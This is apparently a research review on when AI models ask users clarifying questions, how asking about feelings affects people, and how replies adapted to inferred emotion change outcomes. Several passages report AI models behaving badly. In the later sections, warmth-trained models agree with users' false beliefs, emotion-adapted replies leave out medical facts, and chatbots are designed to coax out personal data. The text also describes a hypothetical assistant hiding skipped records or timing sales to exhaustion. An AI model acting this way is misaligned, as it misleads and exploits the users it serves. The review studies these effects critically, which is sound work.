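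The assistant recovered 14.8 per cent of the hidden details by guessing, without asking any questions. When it could ask one question per detail, it recovered only 27.7 per cent, so most of its questions were wasted. After training on simulated conversations, it recovered 78.2 per cent with the same number of questions. The trained assistant was no better at guessing (13.6 per cent without questions), so the improvement came from what it asked.

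M R and colleagues then gave both versions to 76 real people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The researchers scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On average, the trained assistant's final description scored 0.035 higher in similarity to the reference description than the participant's first request did, and the untrained assistant's scored 0.018 higher. The gains for the images were 0.016 and 0.009, respectively.

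People answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267. Counting only questions would therefore overstate how much effort the training saved.

Both assistants in the human study asked questions, so the study compares good questions with poor ones and does not measure how much people gained from being asked at all. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which made them unusually certain of what they wanted. The similarity scores cannot establish that people preferred the trained assistant's images.

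*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, did include a condition without questions. Its 100 tasks were based on jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then wrote the software with no further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every test.

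| Agent | No questions | After questions | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When models asked questions about incomplete requests, they closed between half and two-thirds of the performance gap between those requests and complete ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67 per cent of the tasks after asking.

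These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. The tests depend on details that an agent can seldom guess, such as how to start the program and what its output should look like, and the agents had instructions to ask about them. Another model also checked each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it, which doesn't happen with real clients.

### When the user answers badly

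In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when users' answers are less helpful. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and used language models to write replies from six kinds of user. One gives a precise answer and one refuses to answer. The others are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or get facts wrong. This produced 6,120 short conversations. At each turn, a model had to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering the request, and the benchmark marked that choice as right or wrong.

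In Luo and colleagues' scheme, the model should go ahead after a precise answer or a refusal, and ask again after any of the other four replies. The table gives the percentage of correct choices after the user's first reply for five of the ten models. The last row is the calculated score for a system that always asks again.

| Model | Precise answer | Vague answer | Refusal | Average of all six |
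|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 85.1 | 39.0 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 14.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 72.9 | 57.9 |
| Always ask again | 0 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially in longer conversations. This was true of Qwen 2.5 7B, whose accuracy fell from 87 per cent on the first turn to 21 per cent on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked too many questions. Claude asked again in 63 per cent of cases where the user had just given a precise answer, and Gemini kept asking after 85 per cent of refusals. No model did more than about ten points better than a policy of always asking, so these models had little ability to tell when to stop.

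Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which tracks the missing information and predicts the kind of user before it chooses. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score from 57.9 to 88.0. But the system picks from the same six kinds of user that were used to generate the test, and real people do not fit these categories so neatly. The benchmark's two options are also too few for practical use, because after two vague replies, many people would rather see an attempt with its assumptions stated than answer a third question.

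### How often models ask, compared with people

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Linguists use "grounding" to mean how people in conversation check that they understand each other. The study is often cited for its finding that language models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. That figure compares users and models in the same chats, where users sought or gave clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the models did so in 2 per cent.

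An assistant and its user have different jobs, so it is better to compare the models with people doing the assistant's job. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant and helped with tasks such as booking hotels. Those human assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the models.

In chats with AI, users corrected the assistant or reworded an earlier request in 23 per cent of their turns, compared with 7 per cent in MultiWOZ. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, while the human assistants did so in 5 per cent. A hotel booking requires a few standard details, whereas people bring chatbots everything from cover letters to tailbone pain, so the chatbots probably needed to ask users what they wanted more often than the booking assistants did.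 A misunderstanding was also more likely right after an earlier one. In the ChatGPT logs, 12 per cent of opening turns showed signs of trouble, compared with 30 per cent of turns that came straight after a troubled one.

Shaikh and colleagues used these logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly in 96 per cent of cases that called for no question, but only 2 per cent of those that called for a clarifying or follow-up question. The labels are less certain than these scores suggest, because a trained predictor chose the requests most likely to lead to trouble, and it did only modestly better than chance across all conversations.

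People often check their understanding after acting, as Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, a study of 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft. One player described a structure and another built it. The builders placed some blocks and asked, "like that?" They almost never asked about ambiguous wording such as "the red end". For 16 ambiguous references to places or objects, the human builders asked no direct questions, while Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant ones about five. The model's instructions required it to ask when anything was unclear, so this count is weak evidence of its ordinary habits. None of the models used the "like that?" approach, which works well when a mistake can be fixed by moving a few blocks.

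Newer models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information in a simulated company, and a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so late, on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the task.

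Gulati and colleagues tested how much this delay matters by supplying the missing information themselves at fixed points in a separate set of tasks. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
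| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal 30 per cent of the way through a task was worth only about a quarter as much as learning it at the start. Learning late which data to use was worse than never learning it, perhaps because the agent then had to undo work. Some of these averages come from very few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

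The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 per cent).

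Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), so Claude had probably missed some useful questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The analysis did not measure whether the questions led to better code.

### How training discourages or encourages questions

Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings of single replies. A rater reads a request and two possible responses and picks the better one, and training makes the chatbot more likely to respond that way. This puts responses that ask the user a question at a disadvantage, because the rater sees the interruption but not the better answer it would have led to.

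Suppose ten raters read the 1 a.m. message, and seven want the script running tonight while three want the underlying fault repaired. A reply that gets the script running satisfies seven of them, while a reply that asks which they want doesn't yet satisfy any. The direct reply will probably be rated higher, so the model will learn to guess what most people want.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes judging a clarifying question by the responses it leads to. Simulated users with different interpretations answer the question, the model responds to each of them, and the training compares those final responses with the direct reply. In the example, asking first would now satisfy all ten people, while replying directly would satisfy seven. If all ten had wanted the same thing, both would satisfy everyone, and the tie would go to the direct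 reply so that the model does not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

M R and colleagues' assistant learned in a similar way, from the final result of a whole conversation. During training, however, it was always given a set number of questions, so it learned what to ask but got no practice deciding when to stop. When it could choose, it stopped too soon, and the share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Training it with simulated users who lost patience did not make it better at dealing with impatient users.

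Other researchers have trained models specifically to decide whether to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague and complete. Reporting both figures is good practice because a model that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may partly explain the pattern in Claude Code.

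### Where answers mislead or run out

A question can only draw out a preference that the user already has or can form on the spot. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, 69 per cent of the requirements that were missing from the client's first request but emerged later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest took longer, perhaps because nobody had asked or because the client needed to see some work first. These later requirements make it harder to follow the advice to settle the goal early. An agent can help by showing a rough version as soon as possible, so that the client can react to it before much depends on it.

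What people say they want can also differ from their *revealed preferences*, which are the preferences their behaviour suggests. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this difference in a 2023 audit of Twitter, which ranked posts largely by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by liking or replying. The researchers asked users about posts from this ranked feed and about the latest posts from accounts they followed. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones. The ranking favoured angry posts hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

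A chatbot developer who treats long conversations as a sign of satisfaction could make the same mistake, since people also keep talking when they are upset or have not got what they need. But stated preferences are not always a better guide. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less hostility but possibly also fewer opposing views. Behaviour is often better evidence of a person's habits, such as whether they read long explanations, while what they say is better evidence of whether they want to keep those habits.

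Users also lose patience with questions. In M R and colleagues' human study, people could answer 15 questions per round and earn a bonus for a close match, but they typically stopped after three. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which tested coding agents with simulated users, found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user kept rising. The questions themselves can also be flawed. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything.

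Another problem is that people may trust an answer more because the assistant asked first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 real people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers everyone received broke a requirement in the participant's instructions. The instructions for buying a car, for example, required delivery within 30 days.

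The people who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The assistant's answers were also tailored to their preferences, which may explain some of these differences. A developer who judged the questions by user satisfaction would still have considered them a success.

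### From wishes to feelings

None of these experiments with clarifying questions had an assistant ask people how they felt, but some of the findings should still apply. Rating single replies puts questions at a disadvantage, whatever they are about. Missing information matters for emotions too, since the models Sun and colleagues tested were somewhat better at naming emotions when given the writers' own explanations. But Lubrano and colleagues' results suggest that naming emotions better may not lead to better replies.

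Other findings depend on the user's wishes staying the same. The photograph does not change while a participant answers questions about it, and a client who wants refunds handled in a certain way will probably still want that an hour later. But the programmer's frustration may vanish when the script runs, or grow because the assistant asked about it. The finding that goals are best settled early therefore does not show when to ask about a feeling, and an answer from the start of a long session may be out of date by the end.

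Simulated users are also less convincing substitutes for real people when an assistant asks about emotions. M R and colleagues' simulated user truthfully reports any hidden detail the assistant asks about. An assistant trained in the same way on simulated users with hidden emotions would learn that asking about feelings reliably produces the truth. But real people say they are "fine" when they are not, and some would leave the conversation if asked.

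Nobody has tested whether asking users about their feelings makes them check answers less, as asking about their preferences did in Zheng and colleagues' study. The effect could be stronger, since a question about feelings seems designed to make someone feel understood. A useful experiment would randomly assign users with a real problem, such as a failing script, to an assistant that asks nothing, one that asks what they want, or one that asks how they feel. It would measure whether the problem was solved, whether users noticed mistakes, and how satisfied they were.

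## Wording the question and limiting its side effects

Asking people about their feelings can change those feelings. Psychologists have tested this on people under stress and people looking at unpleasant pictures. Answering calmed people, upset them or made no difference, depending on the emotion and its strength.

### What answering does to a feeling

Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, analysed results from 102 people who had to count backwards in sevens or thirteens from five-digit numbers. An evaluator criticised people in two of the three groups over an intercom. In one group, the evaluator sounded annoyed and incompetent, to make them angry. The other group heard the same criticism in a warm voice, so that they would blame themselves and feel ashamed. The control group worked alone and got no criticism. Half of each group rated their own emotions before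 and after the counting, while the rest answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

The researchers then measured everyone's heart activity during a calmer memory task. Among the angered participants, the volume of blood pumped per minute was 1.74 above its resting level in those asked about technology and 0.35 above it in those who had rated their emotions. This difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The emotion questions made no significant difference to this measure in the other two groups.

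The blood vessels of the angry people who rated their emotions also tightened, and Kassam and Mendes interpret this, together with the smaller rise, as a sign of feeling threatened rather than calmer. They suspect that the questions made angry people brood, though they did not test this. The angry groups had only 17 and 18 members. The questionnaire had 24 items, including "I am losing my temper", so one light question from an assistant would probably have a much smaller effect. People who watched silent videos of the participants saw no difference between those who had rated their emotions and those who had not, so a developer who used a camera to check whether questions upset people might miss the effect.

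Some research on *affect labelling*, or putting feelings into words, is more encouraging. In *Affect labeling* (Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory, 2022), 79 people viewed unpleasant pictures and chose which of two words better described their feeling. Choosing a word lowered distress for very upsetting pictures but raised it for mildly unpleasant ones. Both effects were small, just under 0.3 standard deviations. In a separate experiment, 63 people viewed only very upsetting pictures, and labelling helped equally whether they chose the word at once or ten seconds later. A script that fails at 1 a.m. is probably closer to the mildly unpleasant pictures, for which labelling made people feel worse.

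Naming a feeling can also interfere with *reappraisal*, which means finding a less upsetting way to see a situation. *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies of Emotion Regulation* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) tested this on 80 people in four groups. People who made up a kinder story about each picture they saw felt 1.66 points better on a seven-point scale. People who said their emotion aloud before making up the story felt only 0.63 points better, and the difference between these two groups was 1.2 standard deviations. Naming the emotion without reappraisal did not change how people felt.

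*Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy* (Ariely, Mokady and colleagues, 2026) reports two online repeats of the experiment, in which people typed the emotion as they would in a chat. Typing it before reappraising removed nearly all the benefit of reappraisal (differences of 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations). People who only typed an emotion felt slightly worse than they had at the start, but not significantly worse than people who just looked at the pictures again. A day or two later, the groups did not differ.

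Nook and colleagues suggest that naming a vague feeling fixes it in a form that is harder to change. A programmer who was about to think "at least it failed before the new database went live" might find it harder to do so after rating their frustration. But the participants were reacting to photographs, and people may respond differently to their own troubles. Ariely and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter users whose negative feelings decreased quickly after they wrote down an emotion. However, those users chose to write about it, and may have done so when they felt worst and their mood was likely to improve anyway.

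Describing the situation may help as much as describing the feeling. In *Can words heal?* (Constantinou, Van Den Houte and colleagues, 2014), naming what a picture showed reduced 61 students' feelings, as did naming the emotion. *Second Language Use Facilitates Implicit Emotion Regulation via Content Labeling* tested 22 people and found that only naming the content helped. Asking the programmer "Which step failed?" might therefore be as calming as asking "How do you feel?", and the answer helps fix the problem.

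### Three questions for the 1 a.m. message

The assistant could put three kinds of question to the programmer with the failing script.

| Question | Likely answer | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| "How are you feeling?" | "Fine", "tired", or a complaint about work | Little about which repair to make |
| "Three failures in a row sounds frustrating. Is that right?" | "Yes" | That its guess may be right |
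| "Do you want the fix alone, or the cause as well?" | "Just the fix" | What to do next |

The open question suits someone who has come to talk about their feelings, but the programmer came about a script.

The tentative reflection is easier to answer, but a "yes" is weak evidence. Suppose an assistant guesses that 100 users are frustrated and is right about 40 of them, which is close to the precision that Li and colleagues measured for language models. If those 40 say yes, and half of the other 60 also say yes out of politeness or to get on with the work, the assistant gets 70 yeses, of which only 57 per cent are true. An assistant can avoid this problem by reflecting the event instead of the emotion. For example, "That's the third failure tonight" shows that the assistant has read the message, and it repeats only what the programmer has already said.

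An assistant can often learn what it needs by asking users what kind of help they want, without their having to disclose emotions. A programmer might answer "just the fix" whether calm or furious, and the assistant can respond the same way in either case. The answer also contains no health information, and the programmer can give it without examining their mood.

In the table, "the cause as well" could mean explaining the fault or repairing it, and neither meaning settles whether the script may skip the records that cause the error. A better version is "I can get it running now by skipping 12 records, or repair the fault first, which will take about an hour. Which would you prefer?" The assistant has to read the error log before it can ask this, but the programmer can then answer without guessing what each choice involves.

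This kind of question doesn't work when there is no task to settle. If a user writes something like "I can't do this any more", the system may need to ask directly about safety.

### How naming a feeling affects trust

Mentioning a feeling may also affect how people judge the speaker. *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) reports six studies of remarks such as "You seem upset" at work. According to Stanford's *All the Feels*, these included a field study of hospital employees and experiments with videos of two actors in a break room. Participants placed more trust in people who acknowledged a colleague's emotion than in people who did not, and the gap was wider for unpleasant emotions. The researchers' explanation is that someone who mentions a colleague's distress may have to spend the next half hour helping, so the remark signals that they are willing to.

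Speakers who mistook a pleasant emotion for an unpleasant one were still trusted more than those who said nothing, but speakers who mistook an unpleasant emotion for a pleasant one were not. If users judge software the same way, telling a calm programmer "That sounds frustrating" is a safer mistake than telling an angry one "Glad it's going well!"

If acknowledging an emotion earns trust because the speaker gives something up to do it, the result may not apply to chatbots. An assistant gives up nothing by saying "That sounds hard", and can say it to a million people at once. Users who realise this may not trust it more for saying so, while others may trust it more than they should. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions felt better understood and checked its work less. Developers should therefore not treat a rise in trust as proof that the assistant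 read the emotion correctly, especially as people can gain trust even when they guess wrong.

### Advice or listening

*When support is needed* describes optimal matching theory, which holds that support helps most when its type fits the need. People sometimes state their need, as when they ask a factual question, and sometimes only imply it by describing their troubles. A mismatch can do harm. *From exercise dose to social dose*, a review of group exercise for lonely people, gives the example of offering advice to someone who wants their feelings taken seriously.

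Upset people do not always want sympathy. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people described a stressful event and then received a supportive message. Messages that offered another way to see the event reduced their distress, while purely emotional support reduced it no more than silence did. Given the experiments on naming emotions, an assistant that plans to suggest another way of seeing a problem may do better not to ask the user to name a feeling first.

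Language models already respond differently according to the need they detect. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that models gave more comfort to people who were venting than to people who asked for advice, and agreed more with their account of what happened and who was to blame. Ordinary readers noticed some of these differences more easily than others. If a model mistakes someone seeking advice for someone venting, it may agree with their story when they needed it questioned, and they may not realise it. In *HEART* (2026), a comparison of supportive conversations, models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people varied their approach more.

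The dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, in *Do You Want to Be Helped, Heard or Hugged?*, recommends asking people that question because it gives them some control. It suggests leaving out the hug where it would be out of place, and adds that some people want help only after they feel heard. A commenter on the forum post *The Desired Response* would ask only as a last resort, preferring to suggest a solution and see whether the other person takes it up or says more about their feelings. Both recommendations are opinions, not experimental findings, but the commenter's method has the advantage of giving advice to people who want it without asking them another question. In a chat, an AI system could suggest a solution and also offer to listen: "Have you checked the date format? Happy to just listen if you'd rather."

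### A computer that asked about frustration

The program that Picard and two colleagues built for frustrated game players is still one of the few direct tests of a computer that asks about feelings. In Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, a short report on work they later published in full in 2002, 70 people played a web game for five minutes. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. Everyone then filled in one of three on-screen questionnaires:

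- One ignored emotion and gave no chance to report a problem.
- One asked open questions, so that people could describe the problem and vent.
- One asked mostly the same open questions, but also responded to the player's answer about how frustrated they felt. It said the answer back ("it sounds like you felt really frustrated"), asked "Is that about right?", sympathised and apologised.

The players then had to play a smooth but deliberately dull version for three minutes, and could go on for up to 20. Those who had received the supportive responses played significantly longer than those whose emotions the computer ignored (by about 0.8 standard deviations) and those who could vent (by about 1.2). Players who could vent did not play longer than those whose emotions were ignored.

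Asking an open question and then doing nothing with the answer therefore seems to have achieved little. The supportive program repeated a feeling the player had just reported, so its reflection was much less likely to be wrong than a guess based on tone. But the experiment cannot show whether the check, the sympathy or the apology made the difference, because the same group got all three.

It is also unclear why people played longer. Klein and colleagues attribute this to relief from frustration, but the supportive program had a similar effect on people whose game had never frozen. Players may have liked the polite computer or felt they owed it something. A company could use the same technique to keep people using a bad product, and Klein and colleagues discuss possible misuse in the full article.

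Recent chatbot experiments don't establish whether it is better to ask users about their emotions or guess them. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), users rated a chatbot that responded to emotion as more capable, trustworthy and understanding than one that did not. This supports responding to emotion, but neither chatbot asked users how they felt. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), an agent steered conversations towards a chosen emotion, a language model judged the user's state, and users marked their own emotions on a grid. That design can measure how well the model's guesses match users' reports, but not whether guessing or asking leads to a better conversation.

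### What people tell machines

People often have good reasons to confide in software. The Reddit users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) valued its constant availability, the absence of judgement, and not burdening another person. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 38 of 64 participants preferred a chatbot's questions to an open survey form, and ten preferred the form. One participant said the chatbot led them to give more detail than they normally would.

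This openness has limits. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Their willingness to disclose averaged 3.85 with a chatbot and 4.78 with a doctor in person, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average for a doctor who typed was 4.23, not significantly different from the chatbot's, but this comparison is hard to interpret because many people in that group thought they had chatted with a machine. Imagining a consultation also differs from being alone at night with a chatbot that replies at once.

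The greater danger for a developer may be that people tell a friendly assistant too much. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to ones built to collect personal data. More than 90 per cent of those who used the data-collecting chatbots gave some personal information, compared with 24 per cent of people given a voluntary form.

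Chatbots that asked bluntly collected the most information, but people found them intrusive and more often gave them false answers. Chatbots that offered sympathy and reassurance collected less than the blunt ones but clearly more than ordinary chatbots. People trusted the sympathetic chatbots as much as ordinary ones and were no more likely to report giving them false information.

An honest developer can produce the same effect by accident. A caring tone, a question about feelings and an interested follow-up may lead someone who wanted help fixing a script to mention their divorce and their medication. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) notes that people also regard language models as confidential, although the company may keep the conversation. In the survey behind *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information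 than identifying details. Withholding those details offers little protection to someone who is logged in under their own name.

### Rules for asking

An assistant should ask about the task before starting if the answer would change the work. It should save questions about feelings for a natural pause, as Klein and colleagues did by waiting for the game to end. Kassam and Mendes found a response that looked harmful when angry people were interrupted with a rating scale. Waiting a few seconds probably makes no difference.

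One question on one subject is usually enough. Regular mood check-ins need extra care, because Kassam and Mendes cite research in which frequently rating their happiness made people prone to depression or anxiety less happy later. An app that offers check-ins should let users choose how often the check-ins appear and turn them off.

**Refusal.** In Picard's 2005 slides on the game experiment, one step is to check whether the user is willing to talk before the computer begins to listen. An assistant can make refusal easy by saying what it will do if it gets no answer, as in "Unless you'd rather wait, I'll run it on a copy and list the skipped records." The user must be able to undo this default action. After a refusal, the assistant should carry on with the work without rephrasing the question and asking again.

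**Leading wording.** Tags such as "aren't you?" push people to agree, and so do emotion words the user has not used. A choice between two options can also mislead if the right answer is missing, so the assistant should leave room for "something else".

The assistant should ask only for information it will use, and it should say why it is asking. If the programmer mentions a divorce while explaining a deadline, the next question should be about the deadline.

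| Poor question | Sign of failure | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "How are you feeling?" in reply to a repair request | "Fine", or the user repeats the request | "Does this have to run tonight?" |
| "You're really frustrated, aren't you?" | Nearly everyone agrees, whatever emotion the assistant names | "That sounds frustrating, or have I misread it?" |
| "How stressed are you, what caused it, and have you slept?" | Users answer one part and skip the rest | "What's the most urgent part?" |
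| "Before I help, tell me how you feel." | Made-up answers, or users leave | "Do you want to talk about it, or carry on with the script?" |
| "You can tell me anything. What's really going on?" | Long personal answers that don't change the reply | "Is there a deadline I should know about?" |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A one-word answer may mean the question was easy, and users leave conversations for many reasons. Developers can learn more by randomly leaving the question out for some users and comparing the results. To test whether the wording is leading, they can pay participants to talk to an assistant that sometimes names an emotion at random, after telling them that some of its guesses will be wrong. If participants agree with the random guesses almost as often as with the real ones, a user's "yes" is very weak evidence of how that user feels.

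## Changing the response to fit an inferred emotion

Once a system has guessed how a user feels, it can change the tone or content of its reply, or try to influence what the user does next. The assistant answering the 1 a.m. message could drop the cheerful greeting and write shorter sentences. It could leave out why the script failed, or even that the script skipped 12 customer records. It could also suggest a paid upgrade while the programmer is too worn out to compare prices.

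| Change | Example | Result if the guess is wrong | Can the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Shorter, gentler sentences | The reply sounds slightly off | Yes, from the reply itself |
| Content | No mention of the skipped records | The user lacks a fact they needed | Only by learning the fact elsewhere |
| Influence | A sales offer timed for exhaustion | The offer probably fails | Seldom, because the timing looks accidental |

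Changing the content of a response is riskier than changing its tone, and using an inferred emotion to influence the user is riskier still, partly because each change is harder to notice. A user can see that a reply is curt but can't see that a warning was left out. More accurate inference would make changes of tone and content suit more people, but it would also let a company that exploits tired customers do more harm, because its offer works best on people who really are exhausted.

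Some changes to a response's content are harmless, such as putting the most urgent step first for someone who is panicking. Influence can be harmless too. A tutor that encourages a bored pupil to finish an exercise is helping with what the pupil came to do, and the pupil can recognise the encouragement. Influence becomes manipulation when the system exploits the person's state instead of giving them reasons.

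### Where adapting has helped

The best evidence of a benefit comes from tutoring, where researchers can test what students learned as well as whether they liked the software. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching strategies that respond to emotion, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues note that students feel a range of emotions even when they use simple programs to practise reading and writing.

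Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues built a version of AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program, that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's posture and face. It then changed its responses to fit. According to The Hechinger Report, it might tell a bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and then offer to help them through it.

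In an experiment, students who knew little about the subject learned more from a tutor that responded to their inferred emotions than from the ordinary version, especially where the material needed deeper understanding. The gain appeared in the second of two sessions. Students who already knew more did not benefit. A beginner's frustration may come from doubting that they can do the work, which encouragement can address, whereas a stronger student may just want the tutor to continue the lesson. A developer who averaged the two groups' results would miss that only the beginners benefited.

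Another tutoring project also had mixed results. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman tested two ways for a tutor to respond to a student's uncertainty, comparing them with a tutor that did not respond to it. Only one improved students' success at the task, and only for women. A developer therefore needs a response that helps, as well as a way to detect the student's state correctly.

*Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts from phone and wristband data whether a cannabis user is intoxicated, then explains the prediction to a clinician. The software infers the clinician's mood from their face, using a webcam, and from their typed questions. If they seem stressed or unsure, it gives a step-by-step explanation in a supportive tone. Otherwise, it keeps the explanation short. Thirty-three people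 tried this version and a plain one. They rated the adaptive version 8.1 out of 10 for clarity and 7.9 for trustworthiness, compared with 6.4 and 5.9 for the plain version.

These ratings do not show that adapting to emotion caused the difference. The adaptive version also used a language model with extra training on motivational interviewing, a supportive style of counselling, while the plain version used standard GPT-4. Participants also rated the adaptive version higher for response time, which reading emotions would not obviously improve, so they may have liked it more overall. Only four of the 33 participants were clinicians or other medical experts, and nobody tested whether participants understood the predictions better. Reported stress fell by almost the same amount with both versions.

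Some participants also found that the adaptive replies lost focus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few replies became so supportive that they did not address the clinical question, and suggest letting users adjust the level of empathy.

How much emotion people want in a chatbot's reply depends on the situation. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 participants compared unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies in twelve everyday situations. They often valued deep empathy but preferred moderation in some situations, and the researchers found no robust difference between men and women. In interviews, participants worried that the empathy might not be authentic and that they might become dependent on it. A developer could apply much of this by matching the tone to the subject of the conversation, without guessing the user's mood.

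### When a kinder reply is less accurate

Medical advice is a harder test, because patients need both kindness and correct information. In *RECAP*, Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues (2025) had language models work through a patient's message in stages before replying. Each model summarised the situation, identified factors such as how much control the patient had, listed likely emotions and rated the strength of each. It then wrote a reply that acknowledged the strongest emotions.

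Two cancer specialists rated these replies 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 for ordinary replies. In three-turn conversations, the difference nearly disappeared (3.77 and 3.71). On HealthBench, a test that scores replies against criteria written by doctors, the largest model's overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.54 and its communication score from 0.58 to 0.64, but its accuracy score fell from 0.17 to 0.14.

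Accuracy fell at all three model sizes. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, so their consistent direction is more convincing. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the models had the same medical knowledge throughout, and suggest that the adapted replies left out key information. They regard the trade-off between comfort and accuracy as a choice for whoever deploys the system. That is reasonable if a nurse checks the facts, but a patient alone with a chatbot can't tell which facts it has left out to be more comforting.

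Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. GPT-4o's instructions, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to express empathy, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings while keeping all the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

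The warm models made more errors on every test, although their training data should have differed from the original replies only in style. The table shows how many more errors they made than the same models before this training. The figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
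|---|---|
| A question alone | 7.4 |
| A question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A question and sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

If 1,000 sad users each asked such a question, the warm model would give about 119 more wrong answers than the original. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the effect. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

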